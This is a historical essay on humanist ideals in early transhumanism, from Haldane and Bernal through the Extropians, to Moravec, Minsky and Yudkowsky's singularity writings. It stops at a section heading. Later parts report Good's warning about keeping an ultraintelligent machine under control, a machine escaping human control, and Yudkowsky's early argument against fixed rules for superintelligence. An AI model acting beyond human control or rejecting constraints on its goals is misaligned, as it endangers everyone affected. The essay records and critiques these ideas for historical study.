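# Humanist values and positive visions of the future in early transhumanism and AI futurism

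## The ideas the movement began with

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and restricted intelligence. A small movement formed around this view in California in 1988, when two students at the University of Southern California started the magazine *Extropy*. Over the next two decades, people from the same circles founded a membership organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, and a research institute for artificial intelligence (AI), the Singularity Institute. They wrote a good deal about the futures they hoped for, and many saw those hopes as an extension of humanism.

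Many of these ideas were already old in 1988. British scientists had imagined artificial wombs, mechanical bodies and linked minds in the 1920s, and in 1965 a statistician had argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would far surpass human intelligence.

### The terms

Humanism is the outlook that bases ethics on human well-being and reason rather than religious authority. *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), sets out humanism's central claims: humans have reason, no fixed destiny or other world awaits them, and they are therefore responsible for their own history.

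The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier use his definition in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist political thought.

The word can be confusing, because scholars in literary studies, feminist theory and anthropology use "posthumanism" for something quite different. Academic posthumanists criticise humanism. They argue that its supposedly universal "human" excluded women and colonised peoples, and that humanists encouraged people to exploit nature by setting humanity apart from it. Transhumanists mostly share humanists' confidence in reason and want to give reason better tools. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti, two prominent academic posthumanists, criticise transhumanism. Farman nevertheless finds both humanist and posthumanist elements in transhumanism,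 since transhumanists claim the Enlightenment as their heritage but also expect machine intelligence to make human beings obsolete.

A singularity is a predicted period in which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. One way it could happen is through an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines sets off a runaway rise in intelligence.

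### From Condorcet to Bernal

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the French Enlightenment, thought that medicine might lengthen human life without any fixed limit. He expected that people would still die, but that one day they would die only from accidents or from a slow wearing out, which could come later and later.

Bell and Taillandier date the modern form of this hope to the period after Darwin, especially the early twentieth century, when biologists combined natural selection with Mendel's genetics. People who understood how evolution had made them could now consider directing it. The First World War made the hope more urgent by showing both the power of science and the weakness of human reason.

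The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane first presented *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* as a talk to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923. The 1924 edition was reprinted at least four times within the year. Haldane put his boldest predictions into an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years later. In the student's account, two scientists produce the first child by ectogenesis, the growing of an embryo outside the womb, in 1951. France produces 60,000 such children a year by 1968. By the student's time, women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of the children in his country.

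Haldane expected his audience to feel disgust. He argued that people accuse the inventor in physics or chemistry of insulting a god, but see a new biological invention as a perversion and only later build rituals around it. He gave the example of milk. Drinking the secretion of another animal is indecent if one thinks about it afresh, but nobody thinks about it that way. He concluded that no values or institutions were safe from science, and that the prospect was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", though he did not claim to know whether it would.

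Six years later, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, went much further in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He named three obstacles to a rational life: the inorganic forces of nature, the human body, and the confusions of the mind, a devil he placed "inside ourselves". In the chapter on the body, *The Flesh*, he predicted that better breeding and public health would produce beautiful people who lived to 120 but would leave the species as it was. He also thought the body was wasteful, because a civilised worker's limbs consumed nine-tenths of the energy in his food although his brain did the work that mattered. Bernal presented his proposal for the body as "a fable", since surgery and biochemistry were too young for exact prediction.

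A human being would begin in an ectogenetic factory and spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, with an ordinary body, free to dance, write poetry and make love. The "chrysalis" stage would follow, a long and unpleasant series of operations in which surgeons rebuilt the organs and grafted on new senses and new means of movement. The patient would have to learn to use them. The final form would be a brain in a short rigid cylinder, surrounded by fluid at a constant temperature and supplied with blood by an artificial heart, lung and gut. Its eyes would look into an optical box connected to telescopes, microscopes and distant cameras. Its limbs would resemble those of a crustacean, and other limbs and senses could operate far away from it, on loan to whoever needed them.

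Such a brain might last three hundred or a thousand years. Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could join a nerve to an electrical device, they could also join it to another brain, by wire or radio. Permanent connections would turn several minds into one compound mind, which would have no such limit on its life because it would replace its members as they died and keep their memories. Bernal thought that each member would retain some individuality, but that a division of labour, and then a hierarchy, would develop among them. Eventually synthetic material would replace the brain cells too, and the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

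Bernal gave this scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance. Scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might change themselves while everyone else stayed as they were. He thought such a split would be slowed because science needed talent from every class and scientists felt loyal to their fellow humans, but he expected both constraints to weaken with time. The unaltered majority might then live on an Earth run as "a human zoo", managed so well that they would not notice. Bernal remarked that this ought to please humanists, who wanted the good life on earth. It would give the majority well-being but hardly the other half of humanism, the use of their own reason, since their rulers would keep them docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom".

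### Huxley's essay of 1957

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, usually gets the credit for the word "transhumanism". His five-page essay *Transhumanism* begins with the claim that, after a thousand million years of evolution, the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. Huxley compared man to someone made managing director of "the business of evolution" without being asked. He argued that man could not refuse the job, because people were already determining the direction of evolution on Earth, whatever they did.

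Huxley described the job as "the fullest realization of man's possibilities", by the individual, the community and the species. He gave the example of a child, who develops automatically from an egg-cell before birth but afterwards builds up a personality, talents and knowledge to an extent that depends on circumstances and effort. He believed most people developed only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity. Nobody knew how much more was possible, so he thought the first task was to explore human nature as earlier generations had explored the globe. He wanted to find out how to bring out understanding and enjoyment in ordinary men and women, and how to teach spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn much as they learn dancing or tennis.

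He then argued that if beauty is indispensable, ugly towns are immoral, and that if understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves, society must make the techniques of education fully available. He also held that people have a duty to themselves to realise their capacities and a duty to serve the community and later generations. He waited until after these arguments to offer the name "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole. He described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities "of and for his human nature".

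Read with the pages before it, the phrase describes fulfilment more than replacement. Huxley proposed no mechanical organs or posthuman successors. Farman finds the omission striking, because Huxley and his colleagues speculated freely elsewhere about space travel and reproductive technology. Yet the essay's closing paragraph promises an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man", and Pekin man belonged to an extinct human species. Huxley did not explain how people could change that much and remain human. Later transhumanists could quote him in support of either remaining human or changing radically. According to the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, the current sense of "transhumanism" dates from Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute.

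### Eugenics among the forerunners

One of Huxley's premises was that the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity". In 1957 he used it to argue for a policy against population growth, not a breeding programme. But he was a well-known eugenicist, and readers would have known that "quality" could have a eugenic meaning. Bell and Taillandier document that Huxley opposed Nazi race science and argued in a 1936 essay that eugenicists should want an end to sovereign nation-states. They also document that in the same essay he compared the genetic quality of the British with that of peoples "in the barbaric stage of culture, such as the Bantu".

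Haldane's position was also mixed. In *Daedalus* he ridiculed the eugenic official of popular prophecy as a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer". He objected to the method, writing that the eugenist's ends would come about "in a very different manner". In the student's essay they are achieved by having a small, selected group supply the eggs and sperm for the next generation, and music improves while thefts decline. The student is a comic figure, but Haldane added in his own voice that biology would probably develop along roughly these lines. By 1932, as Bell and Taillandier report, he was recommending eugenics for a limited purpose, to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" and to encourage exceptional people to have children. He still attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify inequalities of class and race. The forerunners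 undoubtedly held these views, but critics still dispute whether this history taints the later movement.

### FM-2030 and the move to America

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, connects these British scientists with the Californian movement. Born in Brussels in 1930, he moved to the United States in 1948, worked briefly as a diplomat, and taught at the New School in New York and at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Optimism One* (1970) and *UpWingers* (1973) he forecast abundant solar energy, settlements in orbit and the end of death. An "Up-Winger" looked upward, to space and a life beyond biology, and belonged to neither the political right nor the left. From 1976 to 1987 he coordinated a small New York group under that name.

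He called people already on the way to becoming posthuman "transhuman", short for "transitional human". They no longer took the body, the family or the nation as fixed. He thought that computers would let everyone vote directly on everything, leaving government with no function, and that artificial wombs would free women from childbearing. Bell and Taillandier point out that he also wanted a World Child Center under the United Nations to raise the "quality" of newborn life, and that he called it "primitive" to leave decisions about reproduction to individuals.

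Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who popularised cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival), had written of "transhumanity" before him, in 1972. According to Farman, Ettinger discussed Aldous Huxley over several pages but never cited Julian. So the word may have come from Julian Huxley, or others may have coined it again. The later movement often listed Julian as an ancestor, but that does not show which happened.

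Bell and Taillandier find that transhumanism moved from socialism to liberalism between the 1920s and the end of the century, while its centre moved from Britain to the United States and its favoured technologies came to include computing as well as biology. Haldane and Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism, Huxley was an anti-communist liberal, and the Extropians of the 1990s wanted markets to take over from governments. Liberalism here covers positions from social democracy to libertarianism that share a commitment to individual liberty and a capitalist economy.

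The finding rests on six men, two for each period, whom the historians chose for their influence and the variety of their ideas, without claiming that the selection is complete. The shift from socialism to liberalism seems clear enough from those six, but individual cases fit it loosely. In 1923 Haldane still called Marx's remedy "somewhat artificial". FM-2030 seems to fall about halfway between socialist and liberal. He expected technology to make private property obsolete, and a libertarian reviewer complained in 1974 of his "outdated socialist economic views". Socialists and liberals alike expected to improve society mainly by altering human beings, and relied on a scientific or technical elite to lead the way.

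### Good's machine and Vinge's warning

The idea that later divided the movement most came from outside this tradition. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument that made the paper famous is only a few sentences long.

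Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

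Good's argument does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though the writer James Barrat, in a book excerpt on Gizmodo, calls it a "simple and elegant proof". Given the definition, the machine must be a better designer than any human. But an explosion also depends on how much better each new machine is than the last and how long it takes to build, and the definition fixes neither. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, progress slows and there is no explosion.

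Good's condition about docility, which he put in a subordinate clause, is just as important. Barrat, quoted on a Roanoke College course page, infers that control of such a machine "isn't a given". Good wrote that he could not guess the principles later machines would follow. He added that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image", a line that appears in the Virginia Tech record of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

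The word "singularity" came from a separate source, a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to Good's argument in a 1993 paper. He predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Good, by contrast, had made human survival depend on building the machine early.

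## The Extropians and their principles, 1988–2003

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, and Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* as students. Bell coined "extropy", their word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. They meant it as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue came out in August/September 1988 in 50 copies. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading (the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer). The magazine's subtitle was at first "Vaccine for Future Shock" and later "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought".

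### The Extropy Institute and its mailing list

More founded the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. The Institute started an email list in 1991 and held its first conference, Extro 1, in 1994. In his introduction to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010), Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote that the five Extro conferences were the first explicitly transhumanist ones.

The membership was small. Jim McClellan (1995) reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the list in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*. The Institute was an upstairs office in More's apartment, and More admitted that it was barely getting by. McClellan met computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science-fiction films, found the Extropians through cryonics,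 which she had signed up for after a car crash. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, had released a free program that hid private messages inside other data. Robin Hanson, whom McClellan ranked first among the magazine's thinkers, wanted to set up a market where people would bet on ideas.

Most of the discussion took place on the list, where committed members posted long essays every night. In July 1996, after the list had moved to a new server, More posted *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's main document, because many newer subscribers might never have read it. He described it as a statement of attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees". Extropians seem to have disagreed a good deal. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* half-seriously lists disagreeing with another Extropian on at least one point among the marks of an Extropian.

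The list also matters because people who later led other organisations argued there. In October 1998, during an exchange with Mike Lorrey and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, Hanson revised his definition of transhumanism in *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998). He now defined it as the idea that technology would probably change the world so much within a few centuries that many of our descendants would no longer be "human" in many ways, and that this was probably not bad. In the same year, More thanked "Nicholas Bostrom" for comments on drafts of the revised Principles, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. This is good evidence that both founders knew the Extropians' ideas at first hand, but much weaker evidence of how far they accepted them.

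McClellan was amused by the Extropians and rather liked them. *The Observer* introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and he described their special handshake, their new names (More was born Max O'Connor) and their plan for a party at the far edge of the universe. He wrote that it was hard not to dismiss them as "fanboys who have confused science fiction for science fact". But he added that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, and he thought the Extropians' extremism revealed something about the wider technology culture. The *Ottawa Citizen* (1995) ran a shortened version of his story six days later, so readers in both countries got the same reporter's account of the movement.

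### More's case for becoming posthuman

More first set out the philosophy in "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy", an essay in the sixth issue of *Extropy* (summer 1990). He defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies whose followers want intelligent life to continue evolving beyond its human form, and to do so faster, through science and technology and guided by values that promote life. More wanted people to bring this change about, whereas Hanson's later definition was a forecast with a mild judgement attached.

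In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a later survey of the field, More wrote that the movement had kept the humanists' confidence in reason and scientific method, and their belief that people should improve the future themselves instead of praying for a better one. It also held that progress was possible and desirable, though not inevitable. More thought that humanists had relied too much on education and culture to improve human nature. Transhumanists wanted to use technology as well, because they regarded human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, which nobody was obliged to preserve. By this measure Huxley's 1957 essay belongs largely with the older humanism, since Huxley put most of his hopes in education. More denies that the movement took its name from Huxley. He says that it coined the word independently and that Huxley's use was discovered years later.

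In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a talk on transhumanism and spirituality, More (2012) recalled that he had deliberately discussed transhumanism alongside religion, atheism and the search for meaning in his 1990 essay. He had argued that transhumanism, like humanism, could serve some of the functions of a religion without a higher power or faith. In the 1996 Principles he credited religions with providing meaning and purpose, but wrote that they had also "suppressed intelligence and stifled progress". He found his own meaning in continual improvement, which a person can pursue without believing in a creator or an afterlife.

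In 1994 More took this case to humanist readers in "On Becoming Posthuman", an article in the magazine *Free Inquiry*. He argued it at length in another 1990s essay, "From Human to Posthuman", for the German online magazine *Telepolis*. There he defined people as physically posthuman once they had changed their genes, bodies and brains so much that nobody could usefully class them as *Homo sapiens*, and as psychologically posthuman once they had different motives from humans, or at least could change their motives if they chose.

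More then answered people who feared "playing God". He found it curious that even people who believed in no divine creator had this fear. He traced it to old stories such as those of Icarus and the Tower of Babel, and suggested that such myths had once been useful because a failed experiment could kill a community on the edge of starvation, a danger modern people no longer lived so close to. He saw the same attitude in doctors who would cure a disease but not improve a healthy body, as if nature had set the correct level of health. He told those who thought an endless life would be meaningless that meaning comes from a process of "self-overcoming", and that a longer life gives more room for it.

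The essay is weaker where More defends self-transformation as natural, on the grounds that nature tends towards new and more complex forms. He had already refused to treat what is natural as a guide to what is right, so he can hardly use naturalness as an argument for enhancement. His case has to rest on the benefits he expected, chiefly longer life, greater ability and more choice.

He put those benefits in a lighter form in August 1999, when he read *A Letter to Mother Nature* at Extro 4 in Berkeley. In the text that More (2009), in *A Letter to Mother Nature*, posted while he was revising it, humanity thanks nature for language, reason and empathy but tells her that she has "in many ways done a poor job". People age and die just as they begin to become wise, and nature forgot to supply an operating manual. The letter announces seven amendments to the human constitution:

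1. People will end ageing and each decide how long to live.
2. They will extend their senses and devise new ones.
3. They will enlarge their memory and intelligence.
4. They will add a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors that would make them more aware of themselves and help them to adjust their emotions.
5. They will take control of their genes and choose the form of their bodies.
6. They will reshape their motives and emotions, with caution.
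7. They will stop being purely biological and integrate technology into themselves.

More meant these amendments mainly for individuals, who would change themselves "according to our own values", whereas a national constitution binds everyone. He did not discuss people who preferred to stay as they were. Max King, a reader of the 2009 post, asked what status such people would have in the new society. Bernal had raised the same problem in 1929 with his human zoo.

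Max More still saw all this as an extension of human freedom. In *Beyond the Machine* (1997), a paper for the Austrian arts festival Ars Electronica, he argued that people already consist of mechanical parts and that technology could make them "more human than human", meaning less mechanical than they are today.

### Three versions of the Principles

The first Extropian Principles appeared in the same issue of *Extropy* as the 1990 essay, and More kept revising them. Version 2.5 dates from 1993. Version 2.6, which he sent to the list, is dated 1995 in some copies and 1996 in others. The largest revision was version 3.0, More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998). Version 3.11, More's *Principles of Extropy* (2003), has the same seven headings but a different tone.

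| | Version 2.6 (1995–96) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | Five | Seven | Seven |
| Whose values they are | Extropians' | Extropians' | Those of anyone who agrees |
| Growth | Boundless expansion: an unlimited lifespan, expansion into the universe | Perpetual progress: an indefinite lifespan, expansion into the universe | Perpetual progress: an open-ended lifespan, growth "in healthy directions" |
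| Optimism | Dynamic optimism | Practical optimism | Practical optimism, or "proaction" |
| Society | Spontaneous order: free markets and decentralised power | Open society: free speech, the rule of law, no economic system as an end in itself | Open society, with added opposition to "unnecessary hierarchy" |
| Humanism | Transhumanism shares its respect for reason but "goes further" | Humanists are "intellectual cousins" | No mention |

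"Self-transformation" and "intelligent technology" kept their names throughout. In 1998 More added two principles, "self-direction" and "rational thinking", which largely developed material he had earlier put under self-transformation.

More dropped "boundless expansion" because, as he recalled in 2012, some people took it to mean that he wanted to pave over everything in the universe. The new name changed little at first, since the 1998 summary still ended with expansion into the universe "without end". But More did make the 1998 version less belligerent. In 1996 he had wanted to "master reality up to and beyond any currently foreseeable limits" and had attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe". In 1998 he wrote instead that he wanted to understand the universe and enjoy life, and he dropped the attack on environmentalists. He also cut a passage about uploading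 and the closing description of posthumans as potentially immortal.

The change from "dynamic" to "practical" optimism was more gradual. In 1996 More wrote that Extropians changed too rapidly to feel future shock, and in 1998 only that they did not shrink from it. In both versions he promised cures for ancient human ailments, "requiring only that we take charge and create that future". In 2003 he removed that phrase and wrote of a commitment to finding such cures. The old cry of "Forward! Upward! Outward!" became "let's try again with a fresh approach". He no longer claimed that determination would be enough, and the principles lost some of the excitement that had attracted people to the movement.

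AI became less prominent as well. In version 2.6, More had written that some Extropians expected accelerating development to lead to a singularity, but version 3.0 omits that sentence. The 1998 list of technologies that would transform life still included artificial intelligence. The 2003 list no longer named it, though it kept "intelligent agents". In the documents themselves, More gave no reason for either cut. Superhuman machines had become the main concern of some members, but the 2003 Principles show little sign of this.

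The 2003 version does not mention humanists either. Its new subtitle, however, refers to improving "the human condition", which is more humanist than the 1998 subtitle, "A Transhumanist Declaration". More also explained that "we" meant only readers who agreed with the text, not a particular group. This made the Principles easier for outsiders to accept but left the Extropians with a less distinct identity.

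### Libertarianism and More's answer

The change from "spontaneous order" to "open society" was the most political. A spontaneous order arises without a planner, as prices do in a market, and in version 2.6 More treated the free market as its embodiment. He wrote that people were evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which autonomous agents shared power and coordinated through the economy.

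McClellan put the charge of libertarianism and elitism to More in 1995. More did not deny that he favoured markets. He argued that anybody could pollute the air and the oceans without paying because nobody owned them, and that private owners would use them more rationally. He also drew support from complexity theory, since researchers were discovering systems that organise themselves without anyone in charge. On elitism, he said the movement was open to everybody and would in the long run benefit everyone, not only the rich few in the West. McClellan compared this to Thatcherite trickle-down economics.

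The pollution argument starts from a real problem but is incomplete, because private ownership helps only if owners can tell who damaged their property and make them pay, which is much harder for air than for land. More's reply about elitism is a prediction, and he did not tell McClellan what anyone should do if the benefits failed to spread.

He later responded by revising the document. In version 3.0 he took the term "open society" from the philosopher Karl Popper, supported the rule of law, and wrote that Extropians did not regard any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. An open society could contain democratic institutions or hierarchical companies, as long as people were free to leave. In 2003 he also narrowed his objection to coercion to cover only the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection".

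*On Max More's Extropianism* (Bour 2022) describes this as a move from libertarianism to liberalism, and argues that More adjusted his politics as transhumanist ideas reached a wider public and raised new ethical questions. The texts show a move in that direction, but not a large one. More still denied that any group of experts could understand an economy, and only changed his rejection of "central control" to a rejection of "coercive central control". The ten books he recommended first in 1998 still included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of a society without government. In effect, he had stopped making support for the free market a condition of being an Extropian. More later acknowledged that many, and perhaps most, transhumanists of the 1990s had been broadly libertarian.

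### Optimism as a duty to act

More distinguished practical optimism from faith in a better future, which he defined as confidence that an outside force, such as God, the State or even extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. He thought that such faith made people passive, because they came to see progress as a gift, and dogmatic, because they had to hold fixed beliefs in return for it. A practical optimist instead expects improvement to come from human effort, which gives her a reason to start work, learn from mistakes and change her methods when they fail. More therefore considered optimism a responsibility. People who believed that they could improve the world had to try, and they also had to spread the attitude to others.

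This explains why waiting for rescue differs from working for a better future, but it does not show that the optimist's expectations are better founded. A person can trust in technology as uncritically as others trust in God, and work hard because of that trust. In a 2024 thesis at York University in Toronto, Michael Sherbert makes the broader charge that transhumanism is Christian ideology surviving in secular form, and that it retains "an unwavering faith" in a predetermined outcome.

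More had a partial answer to that charge. At Extro 1 he had defended pancritical rationalism, which the philosopher William Bartley developed from Popper's work. It holds that no belief has a final justification and that every belief must stay open to criticism, so an optimist who follows it has to accept evidence that her hopes are mistaken. More also repeatedly denied that progress was inevitable. Sherbert's description therefore does not fit the stated doctrine well, but it better fits some of More's sentences, such as his unqualified statement in 1996 that the future "will bring a graduation from Earth".

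### Extropia instead of utopia

Max More coined "extropia" for a society that keeps improving and never reaches a final form. In 2003 he described it as "ever-receding stretch goals for society". He objected to utopias partly because they are static. If people can always become wiser, a perfect society designed today would hold later generations to the ideas of less wise ancestors.

More also argued that no group of planners can understand a society of people as complex as themselves, that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, and that people want different things. He concluded that many small experiments would work better than one large plan, an approach he called "social parallel processing". Voluntary groups would set up whatever institutions they liked, others would copy the successes, and members could leave the failures. He wanted even foolish ideas to be tried, provided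 those involved consented. He thought reformers should be "radical in intent but cautious in approach".

The argument works well against a detailed blueprint, and it is a fair reply to critics who accuse More of promising paradise. More used it against the philosopher Don Ihde, who he said had confused continual improvement with a wish for final perfection. But More left the contents of the good society open by settling its rules in advance. Consent, free speech and the right to leave were not open to experiment in extropia, and he ruled out theocracies and authoritarian states altogether.

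Those rules suit some experiments better than others. Someone who takes an untested drug to improve her memory bears most of the risk and can give or refuse consent. But if a company builds a machine that could escape human control, everyone on Earth is among "those involved" and nobody can opt out, and people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors.

### Planning for disaster

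More's definition of optimism is compatible with planning for disaster, because a practical optimist believes that effort can improve the future, and preventing a catastrophe is one way to improve it. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" in all three versions. He also had an argument for prudence that few others could use, which was that Extropians expected to live long enough to suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

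The Principles give little help with planning, though. More told readers to acknowledge problems but not to let them "dominate our thinking". He didn't explain how to tell when a danger was serious enough to deserve that much attention, or what a cautious developer should do if caution meant stopping. He called timidity unworthy of Extropians and wrote that they would not "stifle evolutionary advancement". He discussed risk most fully in relation to self-experimentation, where he wanted each person to judge the dangers and take responsibility for the result. Anyone who also felt responsible for spreading optimism had a reason to say less about the worst possibilities.

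Bostrom, however, wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", and he counted the extinction of intelligent life among the possible results of misused technology. Max More later conceded that early transhumanist discussions had tended to emphasise the positive, because the first task had been to persuade people that the proposed changes were plausible. He welcomed a clearer view of the risks, but still thought that nobody could hold the transhumanist view while believing that humanity was doomed. He also warned that a constant focus on catastrophes could make them seem inevitable or, in some cases, even desirable.

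## The singularitarians and the aim of a humane superintelligence, 1996–2004

Most Extropians expected to become posthuman themselves, but some researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence expected machines to replace humanity and did not think this would be bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who was posting to the Extropians' list by 1996, at first held a view close to theirs. He wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible and trusted it to work out what was right. By 2004 he thought that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its builders first solved a hard technical problem, and he had proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people were wiser.

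### Moravec's and Minsky's "mind children"

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would match human intelligence within forty years and would then improve and reproduce themselves. His publisher described the book as an invitation to imagine a "plausible, wonderful postbiological future" in which human minds might take part. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the book dangerous.

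Moravec supported his forecasts with a loose comparison to evolution, which he summarised in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). The comparison covered robots' abilities but left open what they would want. The best computer-controlled robots of the time resembled simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s should give robots the senses and movement of reptiles, and that further growth over the next half-century would let them learn like mammals.

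In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's predictions database, Moravec compared robots succeeding humans to one generation following another. He added that "the robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are." In another excerpt in the database, he said that people could change themselves to suit new conditions or build "robot children" who already suited them. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) explained the family language more fully, saying that the machines would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values".

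Human children usually come to care about many of the same things as their parents because they inherit a human brain and grow up among people. A robot does neither, so its builders would have to start with a copy of a human mind or find some other way to give it human values. Otherwise, it would be a descendant of humans only in the sense that they built it.

Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* He argued that curing particular diseases would not stop the body from wearing out, because cells make too many kinds of random mistake for any simple repair system to correct. People would therefore replace their organs, and eventually the parts of their brains, until they had made themselves into machines. He thought storing what a person knows would be manageable, since experiments suggested that people learn and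 retain at most about two bits a second. Over a century of twelve-hour days, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience half a minute as roughly a year.

Minsky concluded that it made little sense to ask whether machines would replace us, since there would be no clear line between "us" and "them". His conclusion is plausible for someone who replaces her brain gradually and keeps her memories and aims, but it does not cover machines built from scratch, which Minsky also called "mind-children". He asked what they should know, how many of them people should make and who should decide their attributes. He did not answer these questions, but complained that no popular ethical system, humanist or religious, could cope with them. He thought these systems valued only individuals, whereas cultures and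 sciences also deserved consideration.

Minsky had tried the article's ideas on several audiences, and at least three-quarters of the people in them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He found this worrying. He wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children", and that it was our job to see that the long struggle of evolution did not end in meaningless waste. On this view, it matters most that intelligence continues, while a humanist would also want to know what happens to the people.

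### A mind that would find the right goals by itself

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled reading a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* and coming to a sentence about a point in history where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". It opens by supposing that computing speed doubles every two years, and that machines as intelligent as people then take over the research. The next doubling still takes two years, but afterwards the researchers think twice as fast, so the one after that takes a year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have grown without limit. Like Good's argument, this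 assumes that improvements do not become harder to find. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last, the intervals stay at two years.

In *Sites* (1996), his announcement to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay would emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than human and explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Max More had promised people longer lives and greater abilities of their own choosing, whereas Yudkowsky asked them to work for a result that, by his own account, they could not understand.

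Another subscriber doubted him and said that meaning depends on who is judging it. To this subscriber, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), explaining why he was confident that the "Powers", his term for minds far beyond ours, would be ethical.

Yudkowsky began with how a mind handles goals. Someone might cross the room for a tissue to blow her nose, and blow her nose to stop an itch. Questioning such goals is useful, because if there is a tissue within reach she need not cross the room. Most goals lead back to something that evolution or upbringing supplied and that nobody has justified. Yudkowsky then defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. He compared it to the First Cause in philosophy and expected it to be the same for every observer. He argued that a much smarter mind would question all its goals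 automatically and so arrive at the idea of such a goal. If it could not yet say what the goal was, it would adopt the same interim aim as Yudkowsky and keep looking.

He concluded that programmers should not give machines fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because these might interfere with the search. He also wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, then "ethically speaking" he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

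The tissue example does not support the conclusion. The woman drops one goal because another goal, stopping the itch, gives her a standard for judging it. A mind that questions its final goals has no further goal to judge them by. It can form the idea of a self-justifying goal, but that does not show that such a goal exists. Even if a true morality existed and the machine discovered it, the machine would need some motive to obey it. Yudkowsky partly recognized this problem, since he made the result depend on whether such a discovery could override built-in goals, but he gave no reason to think it could.

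### From the search for meaning to Friendly AI

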